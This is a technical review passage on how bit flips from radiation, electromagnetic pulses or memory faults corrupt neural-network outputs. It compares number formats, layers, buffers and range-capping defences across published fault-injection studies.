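A neutron beam reaches the whole chip, including circuits that the manufacturer has never documented. Researchers place the running device in the beam, count the wrong outputs, crashes and hangs, and divide these counts by the number of neutrons that crossed each square centimetre. They don't observe which bits flip, so they can't calculate the share of faults that cause these failures. The experiments require a specialised facility and a finished device, so researchers can't easily repeat them with different settings.

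Electromagnetic pulses are a cheaper way to disturb a real chip. In *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026) held a small coil above a plug-in Intel accelerator while it classified ImageNet photographs. In each trial they fired one pulse and measured the accuracy over 512 images. They could time the pulse only to within milliseconds, which is too coarse to target a particular layer.

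With ResNet-18, 146 of 256 pulses during operation had no measurable effect, 62 lowered the accuracy without warning, and 48 made the device fail. In 61 of the 62 silent cases, accuracy fell below 5 percent and stayed there until the researchers reloaded the network. Silent errors followed 24 percent of all pulses and 30 percent of those that did not make the device fail. With VGG-11, the device failed more often, and these shares were 35 and 58 percent.

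None of these percentages is a probability per bit flip, because one pulse may flip many bits or none. The researchers had also searched the chip beforehand for a spot where pulses had a strong effect, so a random particle strike could have a very different mix of outcomes.

### How many flips does a run receive?

The framework experiments in the previous section used one flip per run. Others set a bit error rate, the probability that any given stored bit is wrong, and let the number of flips follow from the size of the network:

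expected flips = bit error rate × number of bits

A network with 25 million weights of 32 bits each has 800 million bits. At a bit error rate of one in ten million, a run receives 80 flips on average, and about 95 percent of runs would get between 62 and 98. To average one flip per run, the rate would have to be 1.25 in a billion. About 37 percent of runs would then receive no flip, and any average over all the runs would include them.

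Huang and colleagues compare two studies. In one, accuracy began to drop at a bit error rate of one in ten million, and in the other only above one in 100,000. For the network just described, those rates correspond to 80 and 8,000 flips. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to how the two studies stored their numbers.

Some fault rates apply to whole values or operations rather than to individual bits. Debnath and colleagues select each weight or activation with a certain probability and then flip exactly one of its 16 bits. With 25 million weights, a probability of one in ten million per value produces 2.5 flips on average, whereas the same probability per bit would produce 80 in 32-bit weights. They report the loss of accuracy over a set of images rather than the share of runs that end in silent corruption. In TensorFI, the "error rate" is the probability that an operation in the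 network receives a fault.

Another TensorFI mode corrupts one operation of each type in every run. For a recurrent network that recognizes handwritten digits, the silent corruption rate was below 1 percent with one fault per run and around 38 percent in this mode.

### Do several flips act independently?

If each flip corrupts the output with probability p, and flips don't influence each other, then k flips leave the output intact with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one of them corrupts it is

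1 − (1 − p)^k

The Ranger study provides data to test this formula. Chen and colleagues injected one to five flips per run into LeNet and ResNet-18, each flip in a separately chosen value. The predictions below use the single-flip rates of 19.65 percent for LeNet and 19.67 percent for ResNet-18, which count any change in the top class.

| Flips per run | LeNet, measured | LeNet, predicted | ResNet-18, measured | ResNet-18, predicted |
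|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40.2% | 35.4% | 32.9% | 35.5% |
| 3 | 50.8% | 48.1% | 43.0% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 56.7% | 58.3% | 51.1% | 58.4% |
| 5 | 61.6% | 66.5% | 57.3% | 66.6% |

The formula's predictions have the right general shape, but they are too high for ResNet-18 at every flip count, and the gap grows to 9 percentage points at five flips. For LeNet, they are too low at two flips and too high at five. Sampling error could explain some of the smaller gaps, but not these.

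Differences between images may explain why the formula overestimates. All the flips in a run hit the same image, and some images are probably easier to misclassify than others. Suppose a single flip corrupts the answer 10 percent of the time for half of the images and 30 percent of the time for the rest. Using the average of 20 percent, the formula predicts 67 percent at five flips. The true figure would be 62 percent, because many of the extra flips hit easily misclassified images whose answers an earlier flip has already corrupted. Flips may also interact, for example if a very large wrong value masks the effect of a smaller one.

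Neither effect explains LeNet's result at two flips, which is almost 5 points above the prediction. Some pairs of flips may be harmful together though harmless alone, or the single-flip and multi-flip runs may have been set up differently. The published figures aren't enough to tell which. Solving the formula for p gives 22.7 percent per flip from LeNet's two-flip runs but 17.4 percent from its five-flip runs. For ResNet-18, the implied rate falls from 18.1 to 15.7 percent. In both networks, then, the flips after the second do less damage than independence would imply.

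With Ranger's caps in place, the number of flips barely affected the corruption rate for these two classifiers. LeNet showed no corruption even at five flips, and ResNet-18's rate stayed between 1.2 and 1.4 percent. The steering networks were more sensitive because every remaining error shifts the steering angle a little. The capped Dave network's rate rose from 7.9 percent at two flips to 13.8 percent at five.

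The formula is only approximate, but it shows why a result at a given bit error rate can't be compared directly with a single-flip rate. If one flip corrupts the output 0.3 percent of the time, 80 independent flips would corrupt it in about 21 percent of runs. A network with one of the lowest single-flip rates in the literature would then seem to match the Ranger baseline.

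## How much do the number format and the bit position matter?

A bit flip does the most harm when it turns a number into one far larger than the network normally computes. The number format determines how many bits can do this. In AlexNet, moving the binary point within a 32-bit fixed-point number changed the SDC rate by a factor of up to 240.

### How each format stores the number 0.5

Floating point works like scientific notation in base 2. In FP32, one bit holds the sign, eight bits hold an exponent and 23 bits hold a fraction. Apart from a few special codes, the value is

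±1.fraction × 2^(stored exponent − 127)

The number 0.5 equals 1.0 × 2^−1, so its stored exponent is 126, or 01111110 in binary. The first of these eight bits is worth 128. Flipping it raises the stored exponent to 254 and the value to 2^127, or about 1.7 × 10^38. The second bit is worth 64 and is already 1, so flipping it lowers the stored exponent to 62 and the value to 2^−65, which is practically zero. Flipping a fraction bit can raise 0.5 to 0.75 at most.

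FP16 has the same structure as FP32 but with five exponent bits and ten fraction bits, and its largest number is 65,504. BF16, another 16-bit format, has eight exponent bits like FP32 but only seven fraction bits. A single flip can therefore turn 0.5 into 2^127 in BF16 too. *RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain why memory errors can ruin a network's output.

Fixed-point numbers have no exponent, so each bit represents a fixed amount. In a 32-bit layout with 21 whole-number bits and 10 fraction bits, the highest whole-number bit represents 1,048,576. With 5 whole-number bits and 26 fraction bits, the bit in the same position represents only 16.

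An 8-bit integer format (INT8) stores whole numbers from −128 to 127, which the software multiplies by a scale factor. With a scale factor of 1/64, the integer 32 stands for 0.5 and the format covers values from −2 to just under 2. A bit flip in the stored integer cannot produce a value outside that range.

The table shows what 0.5 becomes after one flip:

| Format | Highest bit after the sign | Next bit | Lowest bit |
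|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1.7 × 10^38 | 2.7 × 10^−20 | 0.50000006 |
| BF16 | 1.7 × 10^38 | 2.7 × 10^−20 | 0.504 |
| FP16 | 32,768 | 0.002 | 0.5005 |
| Fixed point, 21 whole-number bits | 1,048,576.5 | 524,288.5 | 0.501 |
| Fixed point, 5 whole-number bits | 16.5 | 8.5 | 0.50000001 |
| INT8, scale 1/64 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.516 |

FP32 has the largest possible error, but flipping only one of its bits turns 0.5 into an enormous number. In the fixed-point layout with 21 whole-number bits, if a layer's values normally stay below 1,000, flipping any one of eleven of the 32 bits can push 0.5 past that limit.

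*From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) rates integers as highly resilient and floating point as the most fragile format, because the largest possible error grows much faster with the number of exponent bits than with the number of integer bits. This is correct for the size of the error, but an SDC rate measures how often the output is wrong, and once a corrupted value is large enough to change the class, making it larger does not raise the rate. A format with many moderately dangerous bits can therefore have a higher SDC rate than one with a single extremely dangerous bit.

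Physical experiments confirm the difference in error size. *The Weight of a Bit* (2026) reports that electromagnetic pulses widened the range of a network's stored weights by a factor of about 10^39 in FP32 and about 10^6 in FP16. In INT8, the scale factor limits how large a corrupted weight can become.

### From single bits to an overall rate

Suppose an experiment flips one of a number's n bits, each with the same probability, and a flip of bit i corrupts the output with probability p_i. Each bit contributes its own probability times its 1/n chance of being chosen, so the overall rate is the average of the rates for the individual bits:

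SDC rate = (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_n) ÷ n

If only the top exponent bit of FP32 can cause corruption, the corruption rate can't exceed 1/32, or about 3.1 percent, even if every flip of that bit changes the answer. With one vulnerable bit, the limit is 6.25 percent for a 16-bit format and 12.5 percent for an 8-bit format.

A rate of 20 percent in a 32-bit format means that the probabilities for the individual bits add up to 6.4. That total would be hard to reach in FP32 if most values were as small as 0.5, but it is much easier to reach in fixed point with 21 whole-number bits, the layout in the BinFI experiments. Ranger's rates of about 20 percent fit the same explanation if Ranger used a similar layout.

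If flips in the fraction bits of FP32 are harmless, a study that flips only the sign and exponent bits will report a rate 32/9, or about 3.6, times the rate for flips in all 32 bits, because it averages the per-bit rates over 9 bits instead of 32.

Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, injected faults both ways. They ran three ImageNet classifiers in FP32 on 1,000 images from 20 classes. They counted a silent corruption when a fault made the network misclassify an image it had previously classified correctly, and they counted runs with infinite or invalid values separately as detected errors. With one flip in any of the 32 bits, they found these rates:

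| Network | Weight faults: SDC rate | Share from top exponent bit | Activation faults: SDC rate | Share from top exponent bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.8% | 99.8% | 1.3% | 96.1% |
| VGG-16 | 2.4% | 99.7% | 1.6% | 39.7% |
| AlexNet | 2.2% | 99.5% | 1.3% | 24.5% |

All the weight-fault rates are below the limit of 3.1 percent, which is consistent with a single bit causing nearly all the corruption. Multiplying each rate by 32 gives the approximate rate for that bit alone. A flip in the top exponent bit of a random weight silently corrupts the output about 58 percent of the time in ResNet-50, 70 percent in AlexNet and 77 percent in VGG-16.

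Geissler and colleagues flipped only the sign and exponent bits in their other experiments to save time. They report rates around four times as high, which is slightly above the formula's maximum, though rounding and sampling error could account for the difference. The formula also fits the 11.8 percent that Gräfe and colleagues measured with exponent flips in VGG-16, since the rate could be at most 12.5 percent if only the top one of the eight exponent bits were harmful.

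### Which floating-point bits can a vision network tolerate?

In *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory*, Mubarik, Kumar and colleagues (2026) injected faults into one bit position at a time across many of a layer's values and measured accuracy on 5,000 ImageNet images. They called a position safe if accuracy fell by no more than one percentage point.

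In ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B0, the whole fraction and the lowest exponent bit were safe in each format. These are the lowest 24 bits of FP32, the lowest 11 of FP16 and the lowest 8 of BF16. In MobileNetV3, only the fraction was safe. The boundary between safe and unsafe bits therefore follows the layout of the format and differs by at most one bit between these three networks.

For ResNet-50, eight bits remain unsafe in both FP32 and BF16. They make up a quarter of an FP32 number but half of a BF16 number. If flipping each of these bits does the same harm in both formats, the SDC rate per flip should be about twice as high in BF16, even though the network is no more sensitive to a given error. Switching to BF16 may also reduce the number of flips, since the hardware stores half as many bits.

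FP16 has only five unsafe bits, and flips in them produce smaller errors than in FP32. That would explain why Li and colleagues found a much lower SDC rate for NiN in FP16 than in FP32 even though a random flip is twice as likely to hit the top exponent bit in FP16.

Since a few bits cause nearly all the harm, results can vary widely between runs with the same number of flips. Ko and colleagues ran ResNet-50 in BF16 with random flips in its weights and activations. At a bit error rate of one in 100 million, most runs stayed reasonably accurate but some fell towards zero accuracy, so the average would represent hardly any individual run.

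### Six formats in one simulator

The 2017 study remains the clearest comparison of formats because Li and colleagues varied the format while keeping the networks, simulator and injection site the same. They used four pre-trained classifiers: AlexNet, CaffeNet and NiN for ImageNet, and ConvNet for CIFAR-10. The six formats were 64-, 32- and 16-bit floating point and three fixed-point layouts. They injected 3,000 single-bit flips, one per run, into each latch, a storage element in the multiply-and-add circuits of the simulated accelerator. The figures below count every change in the top class.

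AlexNet had an SDC rate of 7.19 percent in 32-bit fixed point with 21 whole-number bits, compared with 0.38 percent in FP32. The largest gap was between two layouts with the same total number of bits. Using 5 whole-number bits instead of 21 lowered the rate by a factor of 240, to about 0.03 percent.

In their 2025 retrospective, Li and colleagues give this factor as 260 and describe the two layouts as floating-point formats with 21 and 5 exponent bits. The original paper and the retrospective's own methods section both list the layouts as fixed point, so the floating-point description is a mistake. The original paper also estimates failure rates of 0.42 and 0.002 FIT for AlexNet's arithmetic circuits in the two layouts. These rates are too heavily rounded to determine whether 240 or 260 is correct, so the original paper's 240 is safer to cite.

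The results for individual bits explain the gap. In CaffeNet, which is nearly identical to AlexNet, flipping bit 30 corrupted the output 26.65 percent of the time when the format had 21 whole-number bits and 0.22 percent of the time when it had 5. Bit 30, counting from zero, is the highest whole-number bit in both layouts, but flipping it changes the value by 1,048,576 in the first and by 16 in the second. Only flips in whole-number bits caused corruption in either layout.

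AlexNet's 7.19 percent is an average over 32 bits, so the per-bit rates sum to 2.3. About nine bits would produce that sum if flipping each one corrupted the output as often as flipping CaffeNet's bit 30. The nine highest bits in this layout are worth between 4,096 and 1,048,576, whereas AlexNet's largest fault-free activation is below 700. The actual rates probably decline gradually from bit to bit, but by this estimate, flips that push values well outside the normal range are common enough to account for the overall rate.

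The layout with 5 whole-number bits could lower the network's accuracy on healthy hardware, an effect the SDC rate doesn't measure. This layout can only hold values between −32 and 32, and the simulator replaces anything outside that range with the nearest limit. AlexNet's fault-free activations reach almost ±700 in the first layer and 133 in the fifth.

The gap between layouts also depends on the network. For ConvNet, the estimated failure rates were 2.45 FIT with 21 whole-number bits and 1.73 FIT with 5. Both layouts use the same number of bits, so the SDC rates differ by the same factor, only 1.4. Li and colleagues explain that ConvNet has few layers and few output classes, so even small errors can change its ranking of the classes. A format that prevents large errors therefore does little to protect such a network.

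### Spare range in stored weights

Ruospo, Bosio and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability depending on their Data Representation*, separated the effect of unused whole-number bits from that of precision. To imitate a permanent fault, they flipped one bit of a weight in LeNet-5 and left it flipped for all 2,023 test images. They counted a fault as unsafe if it changed the top class or shifted the network's confidence in that class by more than 5 percent.

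The weights all lie between −0.6 and 0.6, so they need no whole-number bits beyond the sign. Two of the layouts have the same precision, with 16 fraction bits each, but one has 15 whole-number bits and the other has 1. For faults in the first layer, the average unsafe share was 147 times as high with 15 whole-number bits as with 1. The unsafe share differed by a factor of 49 between two shorter layouts, which both have 8 fraction bits but have 7 and 1 whole-number bits.

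In the first layer, the share of faults that were unsafe in FP32 was about a twelfth of that in fixed point with 15 whole-number bits, but about 12 times that in fixed point with one. Any comparison of fixed point with floating point therefore depends on where the fixed-point format places its binary point. All the unsafe faults in FP32 came from exponent bits.

Using fewer bits can also make a network less safe. When Ruospo and colleagues cut the format from 10 bits to 6 by removing fraction bits, the share of unsafe faults in the first layer tripled. Each remaining fraction bit represented a larger share of the number, and a random flip was more likely to hit an important bit. The network also lost about 3 percent of its accuracy even without faults.

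The 8-bit integer results from PyTorchFI fit this pattern. The overall rate, averaged over the eight bits, was just under 1 percent, so even if one bit caused all the harm, flipping it would change the class less than 8 percent of the time. In FP32, flipping a weight's top exponent bit changed the class 58 to 77 percent of the time. The INT8 faults were in activations and the FP32 faults were in weights, but the large gap is what one would expect from INT8's limited range.

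### Why flips from 0 to 1 matter most

Li and colleagues found that in floating point, flipping a high exponent bit from 0 to 1 was more likely to corrupt the output than flipping it from 1 to 0. Ko and colleagues explain that flipping an exponent bit worth w from 0 to 1 multiplies the value by 2^w, while flipping it from 1 to 0 divides the value by 2^w. Division moves the value towards zero, so the error can't exceed the original value, but multiplication has no such limit. Flipping a fraction bit changes the value by at most half its size, and flipping the sign bit changes it by twice its size.

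Most numbers in a network are close to zero, which makes a flip in the top exponent bit dangerous. In FP32, that bit is 0 for any number smaller than 2 in magnitude, and the next three exponent bits are all 1 if the magnitude is also above about 0.00003. Geissler and colleagues found this pattern in almost all the weights of their three networks. Flipping the top bit makes such a weight enormous, flipping any of the next three makes it almost zero, and flipping any of the remaining exponent bits usually changes it too little to matter.

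The same flip can have a very different effect on another number. Flipping the top exponent bit in FP32 gives these results:

| Original value | After the flip |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 × 10^38 |
| 1 | Infinity |
| 1.5 | Not a number |
| 3 | Almost 0 |

ReLU sets many activations to exactly zero, and flipping the top exponent bit changes a zero only to 2. The same flip turns 1 into infinity and 1.5 into NaN, both of which a program can detect. This helps explain why the effect of flipping a given bit varied so much with the original value in *TreeFI*. In that study's exhaustive test of a small ResNet, the top exponent bit was still the most failure-prone on average.

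Activations can be much larger than weights, and different bits are harmful in larger values. In the number 3, for example, the top exponent bit is 1 and the other seven are 0. Flipping the second exponent bit changes the 3 to about 5.5 × 10^19, flipping the third changes it to about 1.3 × 10^10, and flipping the fourth changes it to 196,608. The limit of 1/32 assumes a single harmful bit, so it doesn't apply to such values.

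This may be why the top bit caused 96 percent of the corruption from activation faults in ResNet-50 but only 40 percent in VGG-16 and 25 percent in AlexNet. Each layer's largest fault-free activation ranged from 1 to 45 in ResNet-50, from 20 to 360 in VGG-16 and from 65 to 170 in AlexNet. Networks with larger activations have more values whose top exponent bit is already 1.

Fixed point has a similar asymmetry, for a different reason. A small positive number has zeros in all its whole-number bits, so any flip there adds to the value. In two's complement, the usual binary code for negative numbers, a small negative number has ones in those bits. Flipping one of them to 0 makes the number much more negative, and ReLU then replaces it with zero.

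The effect of a permanent fault also depends on whether the bit is stuck at 0 or 1. Mubarik and colleagues tested both cases on individual bits in three transformer networks, including the image classifier ViT-L/16. Exponent bits stuck at 1 pushed values towards overflow, while those stuck at 0 were typically harmless.

### Capping values as a test of the cause

The evidence so far links corruption to bits that can produce large values. Capping those values, as Chen and colleagues did, tests this link directly, and it removed about 97 percent of the corruption from the same kind of faults. The share of corruption that depends on large values could be even higher, because a cap doesn't restore the original number, and some of the remaining corruption may come from these partly repaired values.

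The symptom detector that Li and colleagues proposed in 2017 also uses each layer's fault-free range, plus a 10 percent margin, but it raises an alarm instead of correcting the value. In tests with AlexNet, CaffeNet and NiN, it caught 92.5 percent of the faults that caused silent corruption.

Li and colleagues calculate their reported precision of 90.21 percent by dividing the harmless faults that triggered an alarm by all injected faults and subtracting the result from one, whereas precision normally means the share of alarms that are correct. So 9.79 percent of all injected faults were harmless but still triggered an alarm. If 2 percent of faults caused silent corruption, for example, the detector would raise 9.79 false alarms for every 1.85 correct ones, and only about one alarm in six would be correct.

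Values outside the range seen in fault-free runs are common in corrupted runs, but they don't always cause corruption. In AlexNet with FP16, about 80 percent of the erroneous values that led to a wrong class were outside that range, compared with 9.67 percent of those that didn't lead to a wrong class.

Geissler and colleagues found a much closer link in FP32 between out-of-range activations and wrong or invalid outputs. They measured each layer's normal activation range on 143,000 training images, then recorded whether any activation fell outside it after a fault. More than 99 percent of the weight faults that pushed an activation out of range ended in silent corruption or an infinite or invalid value. When every activation stayed in range, the network misclassified at most about 2 images in 10,000. The range check caught 98.9 to 99.7 percent of the silent corruption from weight faults and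 at least 99.4 percent of that from activation faults.

The errors may differ in size from those in the 2017 result. Flipping the top exponent bit in FP32 can produce values around 10^38, which almost certainly fall outside the normal range and are hard for later layers to absorb. In FP16 and fixed point, many errors are only slightly outside the range or still inside it.

### What capping fails to catch

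The value chosen to replace an out-of-range number matters, especially for weight faults. Geissler and colleagues compared Ranger, which sets the number to the nearest limit, with Clipper, which sets it to zero. With one weight fault per image, Clipper reduced the silent corruption rate by a factor of more than 50 in all three networks. Ranger was much less effective, particularly in VGG-16 and AlexNet.

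This difference may arise because one flipped bit in a kernel weight can corrupt a whole grid of activations. Ranger sets many of these activations to the maximum, as if the kernel's pattern were present everywhere, while Clipper removes that false signal. For activation faults, which start with a single wrong value, Ranger worked well in ResNet-50 and VGG-16 but less well in AlexNet.

A cap cannot catch an error that stays within the normal range. For this reason, Li and colleagues left ConvNet and the two fixed-point layouts with 5 whole-number bits out of their detector tests. These layouts already prevent very large values, so the remaining corruption comes from values within the normal range. For these errors, they propose building the latches for the most sensitive bits from sturdier circuits. They estimate that in AlexNet this would reduce the latches' failure rate a hundredfold with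 20 to 25 percent more latch area.

Capping is also weak in the last fully connected layer, because a wrong score there can lie within the normal range and still exceed the correct one. Chen and colleagues left this layer out of their tests.

The way a network calculates its output can limit Ranger's benefit. In the two steering networks, Ranger reduced the corruption rate, averaged over the four error thresholds, from 24.98 to 0.49 percent in Comma.ai but only from 20.42 to 7.35 percent in Dave. Dave's final step uses the arctangent function to produce an angle in radians. Chen and colleagues attribute the weaker result to this step because a small change in its input can shift the angle considerably. A version they trained to give the angle in degrees was more accurate, and Ranger protected it better.

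Reducing the number of corruptions doesn't necessarily make the remaining ones milder. Geissler and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on traffic-camera images and treated an error as critical if it misclassified a road user as something less vulnerable, such as a pedestrian as a car or as background. Range restriction reduced critical and other errors in roughly the same proportion. Up to 78 percent of the silent corruptions that remained after activation faults were still critical.

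## How do the network, the layer and the place of the fault change the rate?

In the accelerator that Li and colleagues simulated, a bit flip in the main on-chip memory corrupted the output 69.70 percent of the time for ConvNet and 0.16 percent of the time for AlexNet. Both networks used the same number format and memory, so the network can matter as much as the format. The rate also depends on where the fault occurs. In AlexNet, a flip in the memory that holds the kernels was about twenty times as likely to corrupt the output as one in the main on-chip memory.

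### How layers mask an error

In AlexNet, pooling and ReLU keep about 84 percent of faults in the arithmetic circuits from reaching the last layer, but a bit flip that produces a large positive number gets through both.

Some normalization layers shrink exactly these large errors. AlexNet and CaffeNet have a local response normalization (LRN) layer after each of their first two convolutional layers. LRN divides each value by a quantity that depends on the values at the same position in neighbouring grids. In the original AlexNet design, a value a becomes

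a ÷ (2 + 0.0001 × S)^0.75

where S is the sum of the squares of a and up to four neighbours. If the neighbours are small, a value of 10 becomes about 5.9. A corrupted value of 1,000,000 becomes 1, because S includes its own square. The largest positive output is about 52, which comes from an input of 200, so the layer works like a built-in cap. The corrupted value also pushes its neighbours close to zero, but the network loses only a handful of values that way.

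Li and colleagues saw this effect when they injected faults into the first layer and measured how far each layer's values were from the fault-free ones. In AlexNet and CaffeNet, the distance fell sharply between the first and second layers. In NiN and ConvNet, which have no LRN, it stayed roughly level.

Many newer networks use batch normalization instead, which gives no such protection. It subtracts a mean and divides by a measure of spread, both set during training, and then multiplies by a learned factor called gamma. A corrupted value doesn't change any of these numbers, so a huge error stays huge. *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe, 2024) tested a U-Net, a network that assigns a class to every pixel of a road scene, and found that its batch normalization layers always widened the range of the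 values.

Gamma was also the U-Net's most sensitive parameter. Its values lie between 0.1 and 2, so flipping the top exponent bit in FP32 makes the value infinite, invalid, or so large that the layer's output usually overflows. Many of these failures therefore need not be silent.

### Why is ConvNet so much more fragile than AlexNet?

Li and colleagues estimate failure rates for the arithmetic circuits by multiplying the SDC rate by the number of latch bits and a constant, so for a given format, two networks' failure rates have the same ratio as their SDC rates. Their estimates imply that ConvNet's SDC rate is about 6 times AlexNet's in 32-bit fixed point with 21 whole-number bits, roughly 90 times in FP32, and several hundred times in 32-bit fixed point with 5 whole-number bits. AlexNet's SDC rate in the first of these formats is 7.19 percent, so ConvNet's must be about 42 percent.

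Li and colleagues attribute ConvNet's fragility to its having few layers, no normalization and only ten classes. Huang and colleagues reach different conclusions about depth and the number of classes. In their statistical model, a layer that sums m products multiplies the variance of both the normal values and the errors by m × var(w), where var(w) is the variance of the weights. The error therefore stays about the same size relative to the values, however many layers follow.

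Their tests on VGG-11 and ResNet-18 roughly confirmed this. The relative error varied little from layer to layer, and they attribute the variation to non-linear steps such as ReLU. The model leaves out those steps, so a deeper network may still mask more faults because it has more pooling and ReLU layers.

Huang and colleagues also found that more classes make a network more vulnerable, because there are more wrong classes that an error could push ahead of the correct one. When they tested the same two networks on tasks with 2 to 1,000 classes, accuracy generally fell more slowly with fewer classes. This experiment isolates the effect of the number of classes better than a comparison of ConvNet with AlexNet, which differ in many other ways.

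Other small networks are not as fragile as ConvNet. In *Ares*, Reagen, Gupta and colleagues (2018) flipped random bits in the stored weights of six networks and recorded the highest bit error rate that caused no loss of accuracy. In the same 16-bit fixed-point format, a small digit classifier tolerated 6 flips per million bits, and VGG16 tolerated 4 per billion. VGG16 has about 225 times as many weights, so these rates correspond to about 58 flips in the digit classifier and 9 in VGG16, which means the small network still tolerated about seven times as many flips in total.

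ConvNet's narrow range of values may explain part of its high rate. In fault-free runs, the largest value in its first layer is about 1.5, compared with almost 700 in AlexNet. A bit flip that adds 64 to a value adds about a tenth of AlexNet's maximum but more than 40 times ConvNet's. The same number format leaves much more unused range above ConvNet's values, so flips in more of the bits can produce an abnormally large value.

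### Early and late layers

An error in an early layer passes through more layers in which it can spread or disappear. Li and colleagues ran AlexNet in 16-bit floating point and compared the values at the end of the network bit by bit with those of a fault-free run. The propagation rate was 19.38 percent for faults in the first convolutional layer and 1.63 percent in the fifth.

In AlexNet and CaffeNet, the SDC rate was very low for faults in the first two layers, where LRN shrinks large errors, and higher for faults in later layers. In NiN, it was fairly even across all twelve layers. Li and colleagues conclude that the size of the wrong values matters more than their number.

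In all three networks with fully connected layers, those layers had higher rates than the convolutional ones. A wrong value there reaches every output of the next layer, and few or no later steps can mask it.

The U-Net shows how directly a late fault can act. Its final layer adds one stored number, a bias, to the score of each of six classes. All six biases are smaller than 1, so flipping the top exponent bit makes any of them enormous. If the bias is positive, its class wins at every pixel, and if it is negative, its class never wins. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues could therefore calculate the share of pixels that would change from how often the fault-free network predicts each class:

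(0 + 55.09 + 4.41 + 73.05 + 7.47 + 83.73) ÷ 6 = 37.29 percent

The injections gave about 34 percent. The researchers attribute the difference to the random draw, which did not hit all six biases equally often.

Debnath and colleagues measured layer sensitivity in five classifiers with 16-bit fixed-point numbers. They corrupted 1 percent of the values in one layer at a time and averaged the loss of accuracy over several kinds of fault in weights and activations:

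| Network | Most sensitive layer | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Second convolution | 57.85 |
| ResNet18 | First convolution | 39.25 |
| SqueezeNet | First convolution | 31.53 |
| MobileNetV2 | A convolution in the second block | 20.37 |
| VGG16 | Last fully connected layer | 18.25 |

AlexNet's first two layers were the most sensitive in Debnath and colleagues' study but the least sensitive in the 2017 study. Normalization may explain the reversal. Debnath and colleagues report 61.10 million parameters, which matches the AlexNet in PyTorch's model library, a version without local response normalization (LRN) layers. The fault models also differ. Corrupting 1 percent of a layer's weights means about 230 flips in AlexNet's first layer but about 41,000 in VGG16's last layer, which has about 4 million weights. These losses show which layers are most sensitive when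 a fixed share of values is corrupted, but they can't be converted into rates per flip.

Layer size also affects the largest gap between layers that Reagen and colleagues report. In a VGG-type network for CIFAR-10, the bit error rates that a fully connected layer and a block of convolutional layers could tolerate differed by a factor of 2,781. The network's convolutional layers hold 28 times as many weights in total as its fully connected layers, so they receive many more flips at the same bit error rate.

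The ranking of the layers can also reverse when the fault is in a weight. Ruospo, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability of Deep Neural Networks*, fixed single weight bits at 0 or 1 in a LeNet that reads handwritten digits. They counted a fault as unsafe if it changed the top class or shifted its confidence by more than 5 percent. The unsafe share was about 50 percent higher in the convolutional layers than in the fully connected ones. They note that soft errors show the opposite trend, and suggest that faults in early layers disturb everything the network extracts from the image.

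Whether the fault hits a weight or an activation may matter more here than whether it is permanent. In a convolutional layer, the hardware uses each weight at every position in the image, so one wrong weight corrupts a whole output grid. In a fully connected layer, it uses each weight once per image, so a wrong weight corrupts a single output. A wrong activation, by contrast, affects only a small window of each output grid in a convolutional layer but every output in a fully connected one. Li and colleagues corrupted computed values, and Ruospo and colleagues corrupted weights, so one would expect opposite rankings.

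The LeNet rates also apply to individual layers, not to a weight chosen at random from the whole network. One fully connected layer holds 98 percent of the weights, so it would dominate any average over all of them.

### Latches, buffers and reuse

A latch in the arithmetic circuits holds a value for one step, so the hardware reads a corrupted value there once. Buffers are small memories that keep values close to the arithmetic circuits for repeated use, so a flipped bit in a buffer can enter many calculations.

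To measure this, Li and colleagues simulated Eyeriss, an accelerator with several kinds of buffer. The global buffer holds a layer's input grids while the layer runs. Each processing unit also has a filter memory for kernel weights, an image register for part of the input, and a register for partial sums. The researchers injected 3,000 flips into each kind of buffer for each network, using 16-bit fixed point with 5 whole-number bits:

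| Network | Global buffer | Filter memory | Image register | Partial-sum register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet | 69.70% | 66.37% | 70.90% | 27.98% |
| AlexNet | 0.16% | 3.17% | 0.00% | 0.06% |
| CaffeNet | 0.07% | 2.87% | 0.00% | 0.17% |
| NiN | 0.03% | 4.13% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

In the three larger networks, the rate clearly depends on how much the faulty value is reused. A wrong weight in the filter memory affects a whole output grid, a wrong value in the image register affects only one row, and a wrong partial sum affects only the next addition. The small rates are imprecise, however. AlexNet's 0.16 percent represents about five corruptions, and zero corruptions in 3,000 injections is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.1 percent. The high rates in the filter memory are more reliable because they represent 86 to 124 corruptions per network.

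Reuse explains much less in ConvNet. A flip in the image register, where data is reused only briefly, was as harmful as one in the global buffer. At a rate of 69.70 percent, the 16 bits' probabilities of changing the class add up to more than 11. The sign and whole-number bits can contribute at most 6, so flips in the fraction bits must often change the class too. ConvNet is so sensitive to small errors that spreading them further does little to raise the rate.

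The SDC rates for arithmetic latches in this format can be estimated from the published failure rates. They are about 0.07 percent for AlexNet and 29 percent for ConvNet, if a 16-bit circuit has half as many latch bits as a 32-bit one. Both are close to the rates for the partial-sum register, which the hardware also reads only once before the next addition. In AlexNet, a flip in the filter memory is therefore roughly 45 times as likely to cause SDC as one in a latch.

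### Are activations fifty times more resilient than weights?

The figure of fifty comes from *Ares*, in which Reagen and colleagues report that activations are "up to 50×" more tolerant of faults than weights, but only for the two ImageNet networks, VGG16 and ResNet50. In most of their six networks, activations were about as tolerant as weights or more tolerant.

They compared the highest bit error rates that caused no loss of accuracy, so the factor of fifty does not compare SDC rates per flip. The networks have more weights than activations, and a given bit error rate therefore produces more flips in the weights. The table of networks in *Ares* allows a rough correction:

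| | VGG16 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 135 million × 16 bits | 25 million × 16 bits |
| Activations | 15 million × 17 bits | 10 million × 13 bits |
| Weight bits per activation bit | 8.5 | 3.1 |
| Factor of 50, converted to flips | 5.9 | 16 |

Reagen and colleagues don't say which of the two networks reached the factor of fifty. That network could tolerate about six times as many bit flips in its activations as in its weights if it was VGG16, or about sixteen times as many if it was ResNet50.

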